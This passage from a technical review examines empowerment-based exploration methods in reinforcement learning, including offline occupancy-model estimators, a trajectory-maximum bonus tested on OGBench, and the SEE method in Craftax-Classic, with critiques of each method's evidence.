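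For example, suppose three cells, A, B and C, lie in a row, and a skill moves right until it reaches C and then stays there. With γ = 0.5, the occupancy of C is 1 from C, 0.5 from B and 0.25 from A. The algorithm can learn the value for A even if no recording runs from A to C. Separate recordings of a move from A to B, a move from B to C and a step spent staying in C are enough, because the estimate for A builds on the estimate for B, which builds on the estimate for C.

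### Training fifty skills

The method trains 50 skills together with their occupancies. Neural networks map each state-skill pair and each possible future state to points in a 256-dimensional space. The closer the two points are, the more likely that future state is under that skill. The future states under each skill therefore follow a round Gaussian distribution in this space, which is easy to sample.

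To improve a skill, the algorithm calculates how the effective empowerment of a state would change if that skill took a slightly different action there and all the skills then carried on as before. It then shifts the skill towards actions that increase effective empowerment. Suppose turning left or right at a junction leads to futures that don't overlap. If all 50 skills turn left, effective empowerment at the junction is zero. If one skill turns right, it rises to 0.10 nats, and if half of them do, it reaches 0.69 nats.

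The score is then the log-ratio form of empowerment with the learned clouds in place of the true distributions. For each skill, the algorithm samples points from its cloud and compares their probability under that skill with their average probability under all 50:

Ê(s) = average of [ log pᶻ(ψ | s) − log( (1/50) Σ pᶻ′(ψ | s) ) ], with the sum over all skills z′

Here ψ is a sampled point. The score can't exceed log 50, or 3.91 nats. Garg and colleagues use the score as an estimate of potential empowerment because the skills have been trained to maximize it.

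Garg and colleagues add a little random noise, as Jung and colleagues did, so that nearly identical outcomes don't count as completely different. Earlier methods were very sensitive to the assumed noise, but varying it from 0.0001 to 0.1 in a maze hardly changed this method's final estimate. Perhaps the networks treat similar futures as nearly the same even without added noise, since a smooth function can't easily map two nearly identical states to very different points.

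### Which model errors remain

The method does not use a one-step model, so it avoids the serious errors that can arise from chaining one-step predictions. *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization* (2026) used a chained one-step model as a baseline and found that its errors compounded. With γ at 0.99, sampling futures properly would have required chains of up to 200 steps, which the paper calls unrealistic for such models.

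Errors still accumulate, but during training instead of during use, as *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (2020) explains. Each estimate is trained on another estimate (bootstrapping), so an error about one state spreads to the states before it. If every update were 0.001 too high, the final occupancies with γ = 0.99 could be 0.1 too high. In *Temporal Difference Flows*, Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) found that earlier models of this kind lost accuracy beyond 20 to 50 steps, and their own method extended the range more than fivefold. Garg and colleagues' networks only have to tell skills apart, which is easier than generating a realistic future state, but their average horizon still exceeds the range over which the earlier models were accurate.

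The model also simplifies by making every cloud round and equally wide, so it can't directly represent one skill's future as less certain than another's. It can only move the clouds' centres closer together or farther apart.

With a fixed dataset, the method must predict the results of actions that nobody recorded, and it can't correct its errors by trying those actions as an acting agent could. It then trains the skills to choose whatever actions make their predicted futures most distinct, so training favors actions for which the errors exaggerate control. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes the same tendency for task rewards. When an agent improves its policy on fixed data, the bootstrapped part of its estimates tends to be too optimistic. The score is a lower bound on potential empowerment only if the learned occupancies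 are right.

Garg and colleagues limit this with a penalty that keeps the skills close to the recorded actions. If the penalty is too strong, the estimate misses control that the agent has. They show this in a simulated arena where a four-legged "ant" can push a ball. In one dataset, almost every recording near the ball shows the ant dribbling it. The score peaked at the ball with a penalty weight of 0.001 but dipped there with a weight of 0.01, because all 50 skills made the ant dribble and none made it walk away. A much wider range of weights worked with a second dataset, which had more varied behaviour near the ball.

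In general, only weights within about one order of magnitude gave good maps. Garg and colleagues could recognise a bad map because they knew that an ant has more options next to a ball. A designer working in an unfamiliar environment could not check a map this way.

Finally, the method freezes the score before the agent starts acting, so a state's score stays the same even if the agent discovers that the state offers more control than the recordings suggested. The method also takes all its possible future states from the recordings, so a room that nobody entered can't properly count towards the empowerment of the door that leads to it.

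### Junctions, balls and teleporters

The resulting maps look sensible. In a maze, the score peaked at the two corridor junctions and was lower in corners and dead ends. In another maze, where teleporters send the agent to a random exit, the score dropped sharply at the teleporter entrances. The recordings contain different exits for the same entrance, and no skill can control which exit the agent reaches, so all 50 futures are the same mixture of exits.

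Along recorded paths, the ant's score rose as it walked up to the ball, fell sharply when it kicked the ball away, and recovered as it caught up. For a robot arm with a block, the score rose when the gripper took hold, fell while the arm carried the block through the air, and rose again when the arm put it down. Garg and colleagues attribute the fall while carrying to the gripper having to stay closed, which leaves the arm fewer ways to affect its future. A task may require the ant to kick the ball or the arm to lift the block, yet the score drops during both actions.

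All of this evidence is visual. Garg and colleagues say that true empowerment is intractable in continuous environments, but they could have compared the method's estimates with true empowerment in a small grid, where it can be calculated exactly. Mohamed and Rezende made that kind of comparison in 2015.

### Estimators that fail on recordings

Garg and colleagues also adapted four existing estimators to fixed data. None produced a comparable map.

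The first, based on a skill-learning method called DADS, gave nearly every state the maximum score, log K (2.71 nats for K = 15 skills). This is probably because it doesn't check whether an agent could produce an outcome on purpose. The recordings have no skill labels, so a network assigns a label to each recorded pair of start and outcome, and the estimator measures how well the labels match the outcomes. With the broken levers, the network could label every red outcome "skill 1" and every green outcome "skill 2", and the estimate would be 1 bit even though the levers control nothing.

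The second, called DV after the Donsker–Varadhan bound, was almost unbounded. Like the estimator for the Fetch robot, it trains a network T to tell real combinations of state, action and outcome from mismatched ones. The estimate is

average of T on real combinations − log( average of exp(T) on mismatched combinations )

The second part should hold the estimate down, but it is unreliable when computed from a few samples, and training used seven mismatched combinations at a time. If none of the seven falls where T is high, the network can raise T on the real combinations without any visible penalty.

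The third estimator also failed. It used the same kind of network with a formula that can't exceed the logarithm of the number of combinations compared, here log 8, or 2.08 nats. The fourth trained on mismatches taken from other recordings and found the coarse trends, but its map was noisy.

The methods in this comparison don't all measure the same quantity. The estimators other than DADS measured how much information one recorded action gives about the distant future, whereas Garg and colleagues' method measures the effect of a whole skill. A single step at a junction may give little information about where an ant will be a hundred steps later, even if the ant could go anywhere. Some of the noise may therefore come from the small size of the quantity rather than from the estimator.

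### A bonus that lets the agent leave

Adding the score directly to the reward would again encourage the agent to stay put. If a junction scores 3 nats and a dead end containing the goal scores 1, the agent gets 2 nats less bonus for each step it spends in the dead end instead of at the junction.

Garg and colleagues instead train a network B to predict the highest score anywhere along a trajectory:

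B(s, a) ≈ max over all states sₖ in the trajectory of Ê(sₖ)

Every step of an episode that passes through the junction now has the target 3, including the steps in the dead end. The agent gains by reaching the junction once and loses nothing by moving on. Counting only future states would work less well, because the agent would have a reason to turn back after leaving the junction.

The policy then maximises the sum of the agent's usual estimate of reaching its goal, β times B, and a term that rewards varied actions. Because B covers whole trajectories, it can guide the agent towards a junction from far away, which Kobayashi's one-step score cannot do.

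This design has a side effect that Garg and colleagues don't discuss. B receives only the current state and action, so its output can't depend on whether the agent has already been to the junction. In a corridor with the junction at its western end, recorded agents that walk west are on their way to the junction, and those that walk east have just come from it. Both directions have the target 3, so B gives no guidance to an agent that starts in the middle.

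Taking a maximum also favours overestimates. If the score had an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each of 1,000 states, the highest error would average about 0.32. The real effect should be smaller because errors in neighbouring states are usually similar, though a single overrated state can still make a whole trajectory look good.

### Nine tests with sparse rewards

The online tests used four tasks from OGBench, a collection of goal-reaching problems. Each episode started in the same place with a randomly chosen goal, and the agent got no signal until it reached the goal. The base agent was contrastive RL, which learns to recognise whether a goal lies in the future of a given state and action. Half of its training data came from the recordings.

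Garg and colleagues added their bonus to this agent and to two agents that already explored for novelty. One used RND, and the other used SUPE, which learns short skills from the recordings and then selects which to use, with RND as a bonus. They ran each agent five times per task and dataset. They present the results as success curves and describe them in words.

| Task | Goals | Base agent plus empowerment | RND plus empowerment | SUPE plus empowerment |
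|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm moves a cube | 30 | Better with both datasets | Better | Learns faster |
| Ant in a maze | 25 | Better with two datasets, no gain with the third | Better | Learns faster |
| Point in a maze with teleporters | 41 | Better with one dataset, no gain with the other | Better | No gain reported |
| Ant pushes a ball to a goal | 8 | No gain with either dataset | No gain reported | No gain reported |

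The bonus therefore helped the base agent in five of nine cases and made no clear difference in the other four. It also helped agents with a novelty bonus, which suggests that the two signals carry different information, at least in the first three tasks.

Surprisingly, the bonus didn't help in the ball task, even though the task's map was among the most convincing, with a peak right at the ball. A plausible map is therefore not enough to make a useful bonus. The bonus may have failed because it encourages the agent to reach the ball but gives no information about which direction to push it, which the agent also has to get right. Garg and colleagues don't test this explanation.

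In the ant maze, the bonus didn't help when the recorded behaviour was close to a random walk. Garg and colleagues show no map for this dataset, so we can't tell whether the score was poor or the agent didn't need the bonus.

Tuning gave the bonus some advantage, because Garg and colleagues tried weights of 3, 10 and 30 for each task and dataset and reported the best result, while the base agent had no weight to tune. Even if the weight made no difference, the best of three results would lie about 0.85 standard deviations above the average by chance. The evidence for the bonus is strongest in the ant maze, where all three weights beat the base agent on one of the datasets. In the cube task, a weight of 10 worked well but a weight of 3 helped only slightly.

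The bonus's weight also shrank steadily during training and reached zero at the halfway point, because this worked better than keeping it constant. RND's weight followed the same schedule. A bonus from a frozen score never fades by itself, so the designer has to decide when the agent has explored enough. The benefit of shrinking the weight suggests that even a bonus designed not to trap the agent eventually hinders it.

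Garg and colleagues don't compare their bonus with the plain bonus it replaces, so they argue for the benefit of the trajectory maximum but don't measure it. The recordings already cover the test environments, so the tests show that empowerment can guide an agent's exploration in environments that others have explored, but they don't show that it can do so in unexplored ones.

### Counting the skills that start from a state

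In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) let the agent collect its own data. They treat empowerment as a measure of how many different skills an agent can carry out from a state. If the skills lead to outcomes that never overlap, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of skills, so eight skills give 3 bits.

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues point out that skill-learning methods generally assume a fixed starting state. The learned skills measure how much the agent can do from that state, but finding a state where it can do more requires a second search, over starting points. For example, an agent that starts in a dead end might learn to walk out of it very well but never learn to wait at the junction, where more skills are possible.

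Their method, Skills Estimate Empowerment (SEE), therefore trains two policies. A seeking policy moves to states with high potential empowerment, and a skill policy acts from there. Each episode works as follows:

1. The seeking policy runs for 100 steps and stops in some state s₀.
2. The agent draws a random skill z, and the skill policy follows it for the rest of the episode.
3. A classifier learns to identify the skill from s₀ and a later state s⁺.
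4. The skill policy earns a reward when the classifier can identify its skill.
5. The average expected reward of eight random skills from a state serves as that state's empowerment score, and the seeking policy is rewarded with this score.

This is the variational bound from an inverse model, with skills in place of actions. Each skill is a direction, and the classifier gives it the value

f(z) = z · ( φ(s⁺) − φ(s₀) ) / τ

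where φ is a learned code for the state and τ is a constant. The value is high if the code has moved in the skill's direction.

The handover from one policy to the other was essential. When Ji and colleagues trained both policies from the same starting state without a handover, the agent still learned meaningful skills, but the seeking policy no longer reliably found good states. This was probably because the agent had practised its skills only from that starting state, so it couldn't judge others. The handover only reduces this problem, because the agent still practises only where the seeking policy takes it.

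In simulations with continuous movement, the seeking policy moved an ant to the middle of an arena when the score covered the ant's full state, and to the ball when the score covered only the ball's position. A robot gripper went to a group of blocks and stayed there, and its skills then knocked the blocks in different directions. SEE thus deals with the problem of staying put by using one policy that stays and another that leaves. Two earlier methods did much worse. One of them, Mohamed and Rezende's, was unstable, and its agent mostly stood still in the arena.

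Higher estimated empowerment didn't always mean better behaviour. When Ji and colleagues gave the classifier a more flexible formula, the ant's estimated empowerment was higher, but the ant ended up far from the centre. In the ball task, the ball visited only 280 of 576 cells with the flexible classifier, compared with 539 with the standard one. The flexible classifier could identify skills from tiny differences, so skills could score well without doing anything substantial. Assuming too little noise produces the same kind of false control, and Ji and colleagues also added noise to the classifier's inputs to counter it.

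### Building houses in Crafter

The main test of SEE used Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter, which is a survival game like a two-dimensional Minecraft. The player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, sleeps and fights zombies. The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. SEE agents received no reward for these achievements but consistently completed 7 to 8 per episode.

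Ji and colleagues compare this with about 5.5 for the best earlier method without task rewards. That figure comes from Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, whose method beat RND, ICM and another novelty bonus in the game. Its reward, if the networks learn perfectly, is on average

−D( p(s⁺ | s, a) ‖ p(s⁺) )

This is close to the negative of the log-ratio term in empowerment, so the agent seeks states where its future is hard to predict from its current action. These nearly opposite rewards can both work because both are high at a crossroads. The future there is uncertain if we know only the current state and action, but predictable once we also know which skill the agent is following. The rewards differ at a random teleporter, which should attract Mohamed and colleagues' agent and repel one that maximises empowerment.

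The comparison favours SEE in some respects. To train the classifier in Crafter, SEE copies the game's exact state and runs fresh skills from the copy. This adds 0.9 simulated steps for every normal one, and Ji and colleagues leave these extra steps out of the step count. A physical robot could not copy the world's state in this way. The two methods also use different learning algorithms.

The score covered only the 12 items in the player's inventory. Otherwise, the agent could have gained empowerment by learning to control its hunger or to injure itself. But this choice also gives the agent information about what matters in the game, because 12 of the 22 achievements are for obtaining exactly those items.

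The skill reward raises a deeper question about whether empowerment produced the exploration. Its full form is

r = f(z) − λ · log( average of exp(f) over 1,024 skills )

With λ = 1, the reward measures how well the classifier can tell the skill from others, while with λ = 0 it measures only how far the code has moved in the skill's direction. For example, when two skills have opposite directions and τ = 1, moving the code 4 units in a skill's direction instead of 2 doubles the reward from 2 to 4 if λ = 0, which gives the agent a reason to keep going. If λ = 1, the reward rises only from 0.68 to 0.69, because the two skills were already easy to tell apart at 2 units.

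Ji and colleagues began with λ = 0, raised it steadily between 30% and 80% of training, and kept it at 1 after that. In Crafter, agents trained with λ = 0 throughout completed the most achievements, more than 9, even though the score doesn't estimate a lower bound on empowerment at that setting. Agents trained with λ = 1 throughout, whose reward estimated empowerment from the start, completed by far the fewest.

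This affects the most striking result, that agents surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables early in training. Ji and colleagues describe this as building a house for protection against enemies. If "early" means the first 30% of training, the agents did this while λ was still zero. They may also have done it because placing a plant or a table uses up inventory items, which makes one skill look different from another. The examples are selected episodes, though they come from all five training runs. Counting how often agents build with and without enemies nearby would show whether the walls are for defence.

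An agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to stay alive, because a dead agent has no control. SEE's agents learned to dodge and kill enemies. An agent rewarded only for staying alive also learned to survive, but it did not learn to craft the more complex tools.

### Achievements without a reward to find

SEE shows that an agent can develop varied and useful behaviour by maximising an estimate related to empowerment. Finding a sparse reward is a different problem, because most possible behaviour is useless and only one rare outcome is rewarded. SEE's agents never received a task reward, and SEE did not test whether they would later learn a task faster.

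Many achievements are also fairly easy to reach. On the full version of Craftax, *Craftax* (2024) found that none of the exploration bonuses it tested improved on ordinary reinforcement learning, and attributed this to the game's rewards coming often enough without one. Later achievements are much harder. In *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), an agent trained to reach many goals in Craftax-Classic made a wooden pickaxe every time after a billion steps and a stone one 91% of the time, but it never made an iron one.

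A good test would be to reward only the iron pickaxe and compare agents that start from SEE's two policies with agents that start from a novelty method, giving both the same number of simulated steps, including steps run in copies. Running SEE with λ = 0 and with the standard schedule would show whether empowerment itself contributes anything. Scoring everything the agent sees, not just its inventory, would show how much of the success depends on telling the agent in advance that items matter.
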